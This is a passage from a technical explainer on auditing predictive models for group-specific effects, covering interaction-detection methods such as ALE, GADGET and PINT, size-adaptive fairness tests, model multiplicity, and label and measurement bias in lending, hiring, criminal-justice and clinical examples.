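The right scale depends on the question. Log-odds are the right scale for examining what a logistic model has learned, because the model adds its terms on that scale. The same applies to CALM, the model made of regional curves, because *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* defines it on the log-odds scale for yes-or-no outcomes. Probabilities are usually more useful for examining what happens to borrowers. If the lender charges interest in proportion to predicted risk, a late payment raises the interest charge three times as much for a borrower in group B as for one in group A, regardless of how the model calculated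 the risk.

A simple cutoff gives the same decisions on either scale. Refusing everyone with a risk of 0.30 or more is the same as refusing everyone with log-odds of −0.85 or more. In this example, the lender would refuse applicants in group A at their third late payment and applicants in group B even with no late payments, so an auditor should look at the starting points rather than the slopes.

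Some interactions remain on every scale that keeps risks in the same order. In the lender's original model, both groups have a risk of 0.10 with no late payments, but with one late payment the risk is 0.15 in group A and 0.25 in group B. On any such scale, the groups are equal at zero late payments and differ at one. On the log-odds scale, the first late payment adds 0.46 in group A and 1.10 in group B. Statisticians call an interaction *removable* if some change of scale makes it disappear. An interaction is never removable when the groups' curves meet at one point and separate elsewhere, so such curves are stronger evidence of a real difference than curves that spread apart without meeting.

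### Predictions for people who do not exist

PD and ICE curves can show subgroups that no real person belongs to, because the curves are partly based on unrealistic cases. In an example by Gkolemis and colleagues, two features are almost equal, and both are negative in about five sixths of the 60 cases. To draw the ICE curves for positive values of the first feature, an analyst raises that feature in every case and leaves the second unchanged. Most cases then have one positive and one negative value, a combination that never occurs in the data. The model's output follows a wave for this combination and a straight line for the real cases. The plot therefore shows two groups with very different curves, and the larger group consists entirely of invented cases. ALE avoids this error because it changes the feature only in short steps.

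Herbinger and colleagues measured how often this problem misleads GADGET. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the first feature has a slope of 3 when the third feature is positive and −3 otherwise, so the correct result is a single split on the third feature. They raised the correlation between the two features in steps from 0 to 0.9 and ran each setting 30 times with two models. One was an additive model that already contained the right interaction, and the other was a neural network that had to learn it. Up to a correlation of 0.7, every version of the search chose the right feature in every run. At 0.9, the shares of runs with the right first split were:

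| Local effects used in the search | Additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| ALE | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP | 100% | 97% |
| ICE and PD | 97% | 70% |

In the other runs, the search split on the first feature itself. The neural network's predictions fluctuate in regions without training data, and PD averages over those regions. The network's error on new data was no higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0, so an auditor who checked only the model's accuracy would have had no warning.

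ALE also has a weakness, because somebody has to choose the intervals. Gkolemis and colleagues prove that the variance of the slopes within an interval equals the true variance between cases plus an error term, which grows when the average slope changes along the interval. Suppose the slope for a borrower's debt rises steadily from 1 to 3 across one wide interval, and any two borrowers with the same debt have the same slope. The slopes in that interval have a standard deviation of 0.58, even though the true variance between borrowers is zero. Narrower intervals reduce this error but contain fewer cases, which makes the estimates noisier. RHALE therefore sets the widths automatically, typically with at least a twentieth of the data in each interval.

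### Interactions credited to the wrong feature

Correlation can mislead even if every prediction concerns a realistic person. Suppose a late payment is a worse sign for borrowers without savings, whatever their group, and most people in group B have no savings. A model that combines late payments with group membership will fit the records almost as well as one that combines late payments with savings, and random variation in the data may determine which one training produces. If training produces the first, the model really does have a steeper slope for group B, and an ALE plot will show it. But group membership is only a stand-in for savings, so borrowers in group B who have savings get a less favourable prediction than they should.

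Herbinger and colleagues simulated this situation with four features. The outcome was

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$$

where $x_3$ was a noisy copy of $x_2$, with a correlation of about 0.9, and $x_4$ had no influence at all. Only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact. When GADGET could split on all four features, it also used $x_3$ in every setting, and sometimes even $x_4$. The two wrong features played a larger part with 300 cases than with 500.

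An auditor can look at the borrowers who break the usual pattern, here those in group B with savings and those in group A without. If the steepness of the slope depends on savings rather than group in these cases, group membership was standing in for savings. The auditor can also refit the model without the group column and see whether its accuracy drops. Both checks fail when there are very few such borrowers, and neither is possible if the lender never recorded savings.

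### Comparing the result with shuffled outcomes

Any model fitted to a limited number of cases picks up some noise, so its ICE curves will rarely be exactly parallel. Herbinger and colleagues developed PINT (permutation-based interaction detection) to find out how much spread would arise without any real interaction.

1. The analyst computes the spread of each feature's local effects in the original model, using the same measure as GADGET.
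2. The analyst shuffles the outcomes, so that each person receives the outcome of a randomly chosen other person.
3. The analyst fits a new model to the shuffled data and computes the spreads again.
4. After 100 or 200 rounds of shuffling and refitting, each feature has a list of spreads that arose by chance.
5. PINT flags a feature if its original spread exceeds about 95% of the spreads on its list.

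Shuffling the outcomes breaks their connection with the features but leaves the correlations between features intact. Correlated features can produce a spread by themselves, so the comparison should include that spread. Shuffling the feature instead would destroy its correlations with other features, and false interactions caused by those correlations would then look real.

The shuffled data represent only one of many ways that data could lack interactions, so Herbinger and colleagues call PINT a detection procedure rather than a formal test. They prove that its false-alarm rate is at most 5% plus a term that is zero if the model is no more likely to learn a false interaction from the real outcomes than from the shuffled ones. They expect this condition to hold in most cases, because models usually fit less noise when there are real effects to learn. They also prove that the miss rate approaches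 zero as the amount of data grows, provided the model learns at least part of the interaction and predicts nearly the same value for everybody when the outcomes are shuffled.

They then tested PINT 1,000 times at each interaction strength, using 500 simulated cases. When no feature had any influence, PINT flagged each one in about 5% of the runs, as intended. As the interaction between two of the features grew stronger, PINT came to flag those two in nearly every run and the two irrelevant features in almost none.

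With correlated features and linear effects, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%, even for a noisy copy of an interacting feature, but weak interactions were harder to detect. When the effects were curved and the correlation was about 0.9, the rate rose above 5%, especially with PD. PINT often flagged the wrong feature when a correlated stand-in was easier to learn than the true feature. In that simulation, the outcome depended on $x_1 e^{x_2}$, and $x_3$ was almost identical to $e^{x_2}$, so the model could learn the product $x_1 x_3$ instead.

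PINT does not solve the problem of scale either. Shuffling removes the main effects as well as the interactions, so in the logistic example both groups would have the same risk in the shuffled data, and the ICE curves would no longer spread apart. PINT would therefore flag late payments as interacting, which is correct for probabilities but wrong for log-odds. The analyst has to choose the scale before running PINT.

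### Why interactions need so much data

An analyst can use all the data to estimate the average effect of a late payment. To estimate how much the effect differs between two groups of equal size, the analyst subtracts one group's estimate from the other's. Each estimate uses half the data, which doubles its variance, and subtracting them adds their variances. The estimated difference therefore has four times the variance of the estimated average effect.

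In the lender's original example, the first late payment adds 0.10 to the risk on average, and 0.10 more in group B than in group A. Suppose half the borrowers in each group have one late payment and the rest have none. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect at the usual 5% significance level, the analyst needs the repayment records of about 390 borrowers. Detecting the difference between the groups takes about 1,550. If the difference were half as large as the average effect, detecting it would take roughly 16 times as many borrowers as detecting the average effect.

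Unequal groups make this worse, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. If group B makes up 5% of the borrowers, the required number rises from 1,550 to about 9,100. If only the women under 30 in group B, a quarter of that group, have the steeper slope, comparing them with everybody else takes about 35,000.

These figures concern the evidence in the records. Anyone who can run the model can compute its slopes exactly, even for a single borrower. But to judge whether a slope reflects how borrowers behave, the auditor needs to know the outcomes of enough borrowers.

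### Tests that adapt to the size of a group

Audits often flag any gap between groups that exceeds a fixed threshold. This raises false alarms in small groups, where large gaps arise by chance, and misses small but well-supported gaps in large groups. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) replaces the threshold with a statistical test of the difference between a subgroup's rate of favourable decisions and everybody else's. This is a simpler quantity than a difference in slopes.

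The procedure first counts favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses the standard large-sample formula. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which first assumes that all combinations of the four underlying probabilities are equally plausible, then updates that assumption with the counts and draws many random values from the result. It calculates the gaps from these values, takes the middle 95% as an interval, and reports a disparity if the interval excludes zero.

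The table shows intervals for four subgroups in a US census data set, where the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Subgroup | People | Large-sample interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
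| All Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

The large-sample formula gives the narrowest interval in the table for the two girls. The model predicts a low income for both of them, so there is no variation within the subgroup and its rate appears almost certain. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeated samples from the data, gives the same misleading interval. The Bayesian interval is wide, as it should be for two people. With 1,522 people, the large-sample and Bayesian intervals agree.

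Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be for a test to be useful. If the model gives 30% of the population an unfavourable decision, a group of ten needs at least six such decisions to count as disadvantaged, and if the overall share is 50%, it needs nine. If the share is 90%, the group must have at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below such limits a "no-power zone". A test that finds no disadvantage there is very weak evidence about how the model treats the group.

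Ferrara and colleagues compared the size-adaptive test with a fixed threshold of 0.10 by randomly splitting their data into training and test sets 20 times. In data on criminal defendants in Florida, the threshold flagged one small subgroup in about half of the splits, while the size-adaptive test detected no disparity in any of them. For one large subgroup in the census data, the gap stayed below 0.10, but the test found it statistically significant. The test cannot show whether such a gap is large enough to matter.

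Their main theorem covers any smooth function of the shares of people in separate categories. An auditor could therefore apply it to the difference between two slopes by dividing borrowers by group, late payments and decision. That would create eight categories instead of four, with fewer people in each. The experiments do not cover this case.

### Testing many subgroups

The census data have five categories of race, four of age and two of sex. These form up to 89 subgroups when race, age and sex are taken singly, in pairs and all together. If the model treated everybody alike and an auditor tested each subgroup at the 5% level, about four would still appear to show a disparity by chance. The procedure by Ferrara and colleagues tests each subgroup separately at this level, so anyone who uses it on many subgroups also needs to correct for the number of tests.

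*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) names two common ways to limit false findings when running many tests. Controlling the family-wise error rate keeps the chance of even one false finding below, say, 5%. The simplest way to do this is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0006 for 89 subgroups. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it only limits the expected share of findings that are false. An auditor who will accuse a lender based on one result would want the first method, while an auditor who is drawing up a list for further investigation may prefer the second.

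A stricter significance level reduces statistical power. In the lender's example with equal groups, dividing the level by 89 would raise the number of borrowers needed to detect the difference in slopes from about 1,550 to about 3,600. For small groups, such a correction can make detection impossible. Choosing the few most important subgroups before the analysis and testing only those keeps the correction smaller.

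PINT raises the same issue because it checks each feature separately. Herbinger and colleagues applied it to a spam detection model that uses 57 email features. They discarded the 27 features with the smallest spread, ran PINT on the other 30 at the 5% level, and found 12 that interact. If none of the 30 interacted, PINT would still flag one or two on average. Chance alone therefore cannot explain the result, though one or two of the 12 may be false alarms.

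Searches such as GADGET involve many more comparisons than any of these lists. An ordinary significance test on the same data would greatly overstate the evidence, because the search selected the subgroup for its large difference. A simple remedy is to search for subgroups in one half of the records, write down the rule that defines the subgroup, and test only that rule in the other half.

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

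Even a difference that passes all of these checks may depend on which model the lender chose. Many models can fit the same data well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the "Rashomon effect", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) explains that it is then unclear which model to interpret. Breiman suggested combining them into one better model, but there may be many equally good combinations too.

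The lender's original model and the version that uses district in place of group illustrate this. If the original slopes are the true ones and borrowers are spread evenly over zero to three late payments, the average squared error is about 0.166 for the original model and 0.169 for the district version. With 500 borrowers in the test data, random variation would often hide a gap this small. The lender could reasonably pick either model, but only one would show an interaction with group membership.

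Importance rankings can vary widely for the same reason. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares ten models with nearly identical accuracy and finds a feature that ranks first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that such models can differ in fairness, so a lender can sometimes choose a fairer model without losing accuracy.

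Li, Wang and colleagues studied interactions across whole sets of good models. Their score measures how much a model's error grows when they replace two features with random values, minus the growth when they replace each feature alone:

$$\mathrm{FIS}_{jk}(f) = \varphi_{jk}(f) - \varphi_j(f) - \varphi_k(f)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the increase in error after replacing the features in the subscript. The score is zero if the two features contribute separately to the model's accuracy. One test used a neural network trained on artificial data with known interactions. Its predictions were accurate, but its interactions barely reflected the true ones. A truly interacting pair ranked above a non-interacting pair only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

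They also used the data on defendants in Florida. Starting from one neural network, they rescaled its inputs to produce other models and kept those whose error was at most 0.05 higher. The interaction score for age and race ranged from −0.0009 to 0.0021 across these models. When they instead retrained the network from different random starting points, the scores ranged only from −0.000008 to 0.000006, a range about 200 times narrower. An auditor who retrains a model a few times and gets the same interaction each time has therefore seen very little of the range that equally acceptable models might produce. The wider range depends on the tolerance of 0.05, which is large compared with the scores, and a stricter tolerance would admit fewer models. The score also measures how much an interaction contributes to accuracy, so it does not show which group has the steeper slope.

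Analysts have several ways to deal with the disagreement:

- They can report the range of a result across all good models, an approach that *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* traces to work on feature importance.
- They can look for points on which the models agree, as Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, do for explanations of individual predictions.
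- They can inspect the models side by side. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) describes a dashboard that displays the most important features of each model, although it could not obtain them for some complex combined models.

Computing every good model is usually impossible, so *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, by Li, Barnard and Deng, proposes a way to draw a small sample of good models whose explanations differ as much as possible.

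If the lender already uses the model that combines late payments with group membership, its borrowers face the two slopes even if another model would have avoided them. Disagreement between models does weaken the claim that late payments really are a worse sign in group B, or that the records are biased. To support either claim, the difference should appear in most of the good models, or at least in those that could separate group membership from its stand-ins.

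### True differences that a model smooths away

Models can also understate or miss a real difference between groups. Many training methods pull the estimates for small groups towards the overall average to avoid fitting noise. Suppose a method gives a group's own slope a weight of $n/(n+100)$, where $n$ is the number of people in the group. With 2,000 members, the model keeps 95% of a true difference from the average slope, but with 20 members it keeps only 17%. A method that builds on another model can also miss differences which that model missed. CALM, for example, cannot discover an interaction that its original boosted-tree model failed to learn.

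A model that applies the same effect to everyone can harm a small group whose true effect differs. Suppose a late payment adds 0.15 to the risk for most borrowers but only 0.05 for a small minority, and the model uses 0.15 for everybody. A minority borrower with two late payments then has a predicted risk of 0.40, although the true risk is 0.20. The ICE curves are parallel, GADGET finds nothing to split, and PINT flags nothing, because none of these methods compares the model with actual outcomes.

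To find such an error, an auditor has to compare predictions with outcomes within the group. Even then, the group may be too small to confirm the error. Among 20 minority borrowers with two late payments, the model would predict eight defaults, and on average four would occur. If the model were right, four or fewer defaults would still happen by chance about one time in 20.

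## How faults in the data produce group-specific effects

If a difference between groups passes these checks and is not due to chance in a small group, it still has to be explained. The feature may reflect the facts less reliably in one group, or the outcome may be recorded more often in one group. Past treatment or selection may have altered the outcomes. The feature may also have a truly different effect in the two groups.

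### Features recorded less reliably in one group

Suppose an employer wants to know an applicant's true skill $T$ but has only a test score $X = T + E$, where $E$ is random error unrelated to skill. The best straight line for predicting skill from the score has the slope

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

The error adds to the variance of the score but not to its covariance with skill, so more error means a flatter slope. Suppose skill has a variance of 1 in both groups, while the error has a variance of 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. The slopes are then 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/2 = 0.5. The best prediction is a weighted average of the applicant's own score and the group's mean $\mu$:

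$$\hat T = \lambda X + (1-\lambda)\mu$$

If both groups have a mean of zero, the predictions are:

| Test score | Predicted skill, group A | Predicted skill, group B |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Economists call the resulting unequal treatment *statistical discrimination*, because it follows from forecasting and requires no dislike of the group. Edmund Phelps proposed the noisy-test model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain examined its implications for wages in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). In the model, high scorers in group B earn less than high scorers in group A, while low scorers in group B earn more than low scorers in group A. If the two groups have the same average skill, they also have the same average pay, so Aigner and Cain concluded that Phelps's model alone cannot explain a gap in average wages. They obtained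 a gap by also assuming that employers dislike uncertainty.

Unreliable scores can still keep members of a group out of the best jobs. If a post requires a predicted skill of at least 1, about 13% of group A qualify but only 8% of group B, although the two groups are equally skilled. Forcing one slope on both groups would not remove the problem, and it would make the predictions less accurate. If the groups are the same size, the best common slope is 0.62, which raises the mean squared error from 0.20 to 0.24 in group A and from 0.50 to 0.53 in group B. Separate slopes give the most accurate predictions the test allows, and skilled people in group B would gain more from a better test.

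Measurement errors can also be biased in one direction. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites research that found that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have errors that differ by race and leave some dangerously low oxygen levels undetected. Corbett-Davies and Goel give another example from drug crime. If police catch a larger share of the drug sales by Black defendants, a Black defendant will have more arrests than a white defendant with the same number of sales. Suppose the true risk rises by 0.06 per sale, and police make an arrest for 30% of sales in group A and 60% in group B. Each arrest then represents an average of 3.3 sales in group A and 1.7 in group B, so the correct slope per arrest is 0.20 for group A and 0.10 for the more closely policed group B.

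*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models a related mechanism. In its model, both groups commit violent offences at the same rate, and offenders in both are equally likely to acquire a "risk marker" such as a prior arrest, but people who commit no violent offence acquire markers more often in the heavily policed group. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of each group are offenders and 60% of offenders have the marker, as do 10% of non-offenders in group A and 30% in the heavily policed group B. By Bayes' rule, the risk is 40% with the marker and 5% without it in group A, but 18% and 6% in group B. A model that ignores group membership would assign about 25% to everyone with the marker, which is too low for group A and too high for group B.

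### Comparing slopes in employment and admissions tests

Psychologists have compared slopes between groups since at least the 1960s in order to judge tests for jobs and college places. They fit an equation to people who took the test and later got the job or the place:

$$y = a + bx + cg + d\,xg$$

Here $y$ is later performance, such as college grades, $x$ is the test score, and $g$ is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. The coefficient $d$ is the difference in slopes and $c$ is the difference in level. Under the usual definition, which Anne Cleary gave in 1968, a test is biased for a group if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for members of that group, so a test is unbiased if one line fits both groups.

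Random error in a test can create a difference in level between groups, even when the error is the same in both, if their average skill differs. Suppose the score has a slope of 0.8 in both groups, but average skill is 0 in group A and −1 in group B. The prediction formula above gives $0.8X$ for group A and $0.8X - 0.2$ for group B. These parallel lines are 0.2 apart, although the test measures skill in the same way in both groups. A common line would predict too high a value for group B.

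The method also assumes that the measure of performance is unbiased. If supervisors underrate group B's work and the test is biased against group B in the same way, a single line can fit both groups. Even when a test passes, employers who use it may reject many capable people. In 1989 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that the Department of Labor's practice of adjusting scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery within racial groups was scientifically justified, because the test predicted performance only modestly and the resulting errors fell more heavily on minority workers. Congress outlawed such adjustments in 1991.

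A feature has *subgroup validity* if it predicts equally well in all groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel write that designers of risk scores often drop features that lack it. They consider this reasonable but warn that discarding information can hurt low-risk people in a high-risk group, as redlining does. They prefer to give the model group membership and let it learn a separate weight for each group, which works if the labels are accurate.

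### Family history and colorectal cancer

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) tested this approach on medical records in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They studied 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States, most of whom had joined the study through community health centres. Of the participants, 69% were Black and the rest were White. A family history of colorectal cancer normally signals a higher risk, but earlier research had found that doctors document this history less well for patients who are not White, and patients may not know it themselves.

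In this cohort, 5.9% of Black participants and 8.4% of White participants reported a family history, while 7.2% of Black participants and 4.4% of White participants said they did not know. Yet a slightly higher share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%). The researchers then estimated the odds ratio, which is how much a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer.

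| Model | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models with age and family history | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.38) | 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29) |
| One model without race, full set of risk factors | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| One model with race and an interaction, full set | 1.80 (1.29 to 2.47) | 1.02 (0.75 to 1.34) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A reported family history predicted cancer in White participants but not in Black participants, and the model without race gave it the same intermediate weight for both groups. That model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The model with race was better calibrated for both groups. It also raised the proportion of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black people could have received screening.

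The model's ability to rank people barely changed. Among Black participants, its AUC, the probability that it scores a random person who develops the disease higher than a random person who does not, rose from 0.608 to 0.611. The change in the high-risk half probably came more from a general race term than from the interaction, because that term multiplied the odds by 1.38 for the 94% of Black participants who reported no family history. Among people who reported a family history, the two terms together gave Black participants 0.78 times the odds of comparable White participants (1.38 × 0.56).

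Under-reporting alone is also too weak to explain the odds ratios. Let $R$ be the true risk ratio and $q$ the share of people who have a family history among those who report none. If all positive reports are correct, the records will show a ratio of

$$\frac{R}{1 + q(R-1)}$$

Suppose $R$ is 1.74 in both groups, and 12% of Black participants actually have a family history, twice the reported share. Then $q$ is about 0.065, and the ratio in the records would be 1.66. Even if half of the positive reports were also wrong, the ratio would still be about 1.3. Zink and colleagues conclude that under-reporting is an important contributor, though they acknowledge that other statistical effects may contribute. They found the same pattern when they added education, income and insurance, coded "don't know" differently, or changed the definition of the cancer outcome. But under-reporting has such a small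 effect in the calculation above that false reports, chance or a real difference must also have contributed a good deal. Screening may also have contributed, because people with a known family history often have earlier or more frequent examinations, which can prevent the cancer.

In *Family history of prostate and colorectal cancer and risk of colorectal cancer*, Beebe-Dimmer, Yee and colleagues (2017) estimated a difference in the opposite direction in another cohort, 75,999 women in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of women past the menopause. The rate of colorectal cancer was higher in women with a family history than in those without, by a factor of 1.80 among Black women (1.10 to 2.93) and 1.31 among White women (1.11 to 1.55). Only 98 Black women developed the cancer, too few for the researchers to test the difference. Among women without the cancer, Black women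 reported a family history almost as often as White women (13.9% against 15.2%), and the analysis left out women whose family history was missing. This fits the idea that the feature predicts better where the records are better, but the two cohorts differ in many other ways.

### The dispute over race adjustment

Zink and colleagues published their study during a wider argument about whether medical formulas should use race at all. Opponents say these formulas wrongly treat race, a social category, as a biological one. Their best-known example is the equations for kidney function. Older versions included an adjustment for Black patients that overstated their kidney function, so these patients qualified for transplant referral at a later stage of disease. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that a task force set up by two American kidney organisations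 recommended dropping race in 2021. The national transplant network made the race-neutral equation compulsory in July 2022.

Lung specialists followed in 2023 with equations that average lung function across groups. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* describes this as a response to the underdiagnosis of lung disease in Black patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports estimates that the change improved early diagnosis. It also reports other researchers' warnings that removing a strong predictor could worsen disparities.

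Those researchers can cite *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023), in which models predicted whether the cancer would return in 4,230 patients after surgery. A model without race was well calibrated overall but understated the risk for high-risk Black patients. Adding race and an interaction between race and cancer stage largely corrected this. At the cutoff used, the share of recurrences the model missed also fell from 12.0% to 9.2% among Hispanic patients.

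However, when the researchers let race interact with every feature, or fitted a separate model for each group, the overall AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.73 and calibration became especially poor for Asian and Pacific Islander patients. These models had many more effects to estimate from small groups. By a measure that weighs correct warnings against false alarms, even the moderate version, with fewer interactions, was better than the model without race only for Hispanic and for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, and was slightly worse for Black and White patients.

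Patients disagree about whether doctors should use race. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,750 American adults for *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* and found that 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. About 29% of Black and 30% of Hispanic respondents wanted doctors to leave race out, compared with 17% of White and Asian respondents. For a hypothetical cancer algorithm, more people objected to the use of income (39%) or postcode (22%) than race (9%), so replacing race with social measures may not resolve the disagreement.

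A race term can correct for a badly recorded feature if the outcome is accurate, but it can do harm if the outcome itself is faulty. This helps explain why the old kidney adjustment delayed care for Black patients, while the adjustment for family history would bring more of them into cancer screening. Zink and colleagues name biased labels and overfitting as reasons why adjustment may fail elsewhere, and they regard better data as the real goal.

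### Outcomes recorded more often in one group

Labels can depend on who is watching. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of factory workers: if managers monitor one group more closely, they will observe more errors in that group. Write $r(x)$ for the true risk of an offence at a feature value $x$, and $d_g$ for the share of offences that police detect in group $g$. If detection does not depend on $x$, the recorded risk is

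$$r_g^{\text{rec}}(x) = d_g\, r(x)$$

Suppose that the true risk of a new offence in both groups is 0.10 plus 0.10 for each earlier offence, and that the files give the correct number of earlier offences. Police detect 30% of new offences in group A and 60% in group B.

| Earlier offences | True risk, both groups | Recorded risk, group A | Recorded risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
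| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

The slope is 0.03 in group A and 0.06 in group B, although conduct is the same in both. The recorded risk is twice as high in group B on every row, including the first. This offers a partial check, because if each group has a constant detection rate, a single true curve cannot produce recorded curves that start at the same risk and then separate, as the lender's do. Such curves could arise if detection rose with the feature in one group, for example if police in certain districts watched people with a record more closely.

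The difference in slopes can vanish if the feature has the same fault as the label. Suppose everyone commits half as many offences in the next period as in the last, so a person with ten past offences commits five more. Where police detect 30% of offences, that person's file will show three past arrests and on average 1.5 new ones. Where they detect 60%, it will show six past arrests and three new ones. Both places have half a new arrest per past arrest, so the curves coincide and neither GADGET nor PINT would find a difference between them. But the model predicts twice as many arrests for a person in the second place as for someone in the first who has committed the same number of offences.

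Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, show that adding a feature can move a risk score in the wrong direction. For example, two people might each have three past arrests, one in a district where police detect 30% of offences and the other in a district where they detect 60%. The first has probably committed about ten offences and the second about five. If the district has little influence on conduct, the second person is less likely to offend again. A model that uses district as a feature and is trained on arrests may still give that person the higher risk score, because heavier policing makes a new arrest more likely.

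Their general condition compares the true outcome $Y$ with the recorded outcome $Y'$. For a prediction that is linear in a feature $Z$, leaving $Z$ out improves the prediction of $Y$ if

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)$$

have opposite signs, where $X$ stands for the other features. An analyst can compute the covariance with $Y'$ from the files, but the one with $Y$ requires an assumption about unrecorded conduct. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests from one large American county. They had to simulate the true offences, and whether the model with location did better or worse depended on how they assumed location affects conduct.

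Including race as a model input does not correct a faulty label. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes medical risk scores that include race and ethnicity but were trained on an imperfect label. Measured against a better label (a blood test or a doctor's diagnosis), the scores were too low for every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

The problem is more serious for some kinds of data than for others. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a missed loan payment is exactly the event a lender wants to predict. They also cite evidence that the racial distribution of people arrested for violent crimes in the United States matches victims' reports. Drug arrests are much less reliable as a record of who commits offenses.

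### A serious bias without differing effects

The best-known case of a faulty label comes from a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra help for people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, and did so accurately for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995.

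Cost is a poor stand-in for illness, because Black patients received less care for the same conditions. Their care cost on average $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the enrolled group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

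A search for group-specific feature effects could have missed all of this, because the algorithm does not use race and gives the same score to any two patients with identical files. Adding race as an input might not have revealed the fault either. If Black patients cost $1,801 less at every level of illness, their cost curve would be lower but have the same slope. Adding race would also have made the selection worse, because the model would have predicted lower costs for Black patients and ranked them even lower.

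Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood pressure and laboratory tests. They then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. The share of Black patients in the top 3% was 14.1% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding on 3.7 million patients. A label that combined cost and health reduced the excess illness of Black patients at a given score by 84%.

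Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later kept the cost label but left out demographic features and past spending, which cut the number of features from 150 to 128. On a synthetic copy of the hospital's data, the smaller model found more patients with at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients at every programme size. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that the cost label would have passed a conventional test of validity because it reliably measures the use of health care, even though it was a mistake to treat use as need.

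### Past treatment and selection

Recorded outcomes depend partly on what others did in response to a person's risk. In the 1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Sending them home because of this pattern would have put them in danger.

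Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers considered them too risky to use on patients. The networks had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. They chose logistic regression instead, in which an analyst could change the weight for asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with a few pairwise interactions to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom had died. The model's curves were readable, and it predicted slightly better than logistic regression. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve revealed a quirk in the records, which contained a zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or had not been measured. If staff measured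 one group less often, a zero would more often mean a missing measurement in that group than in others.

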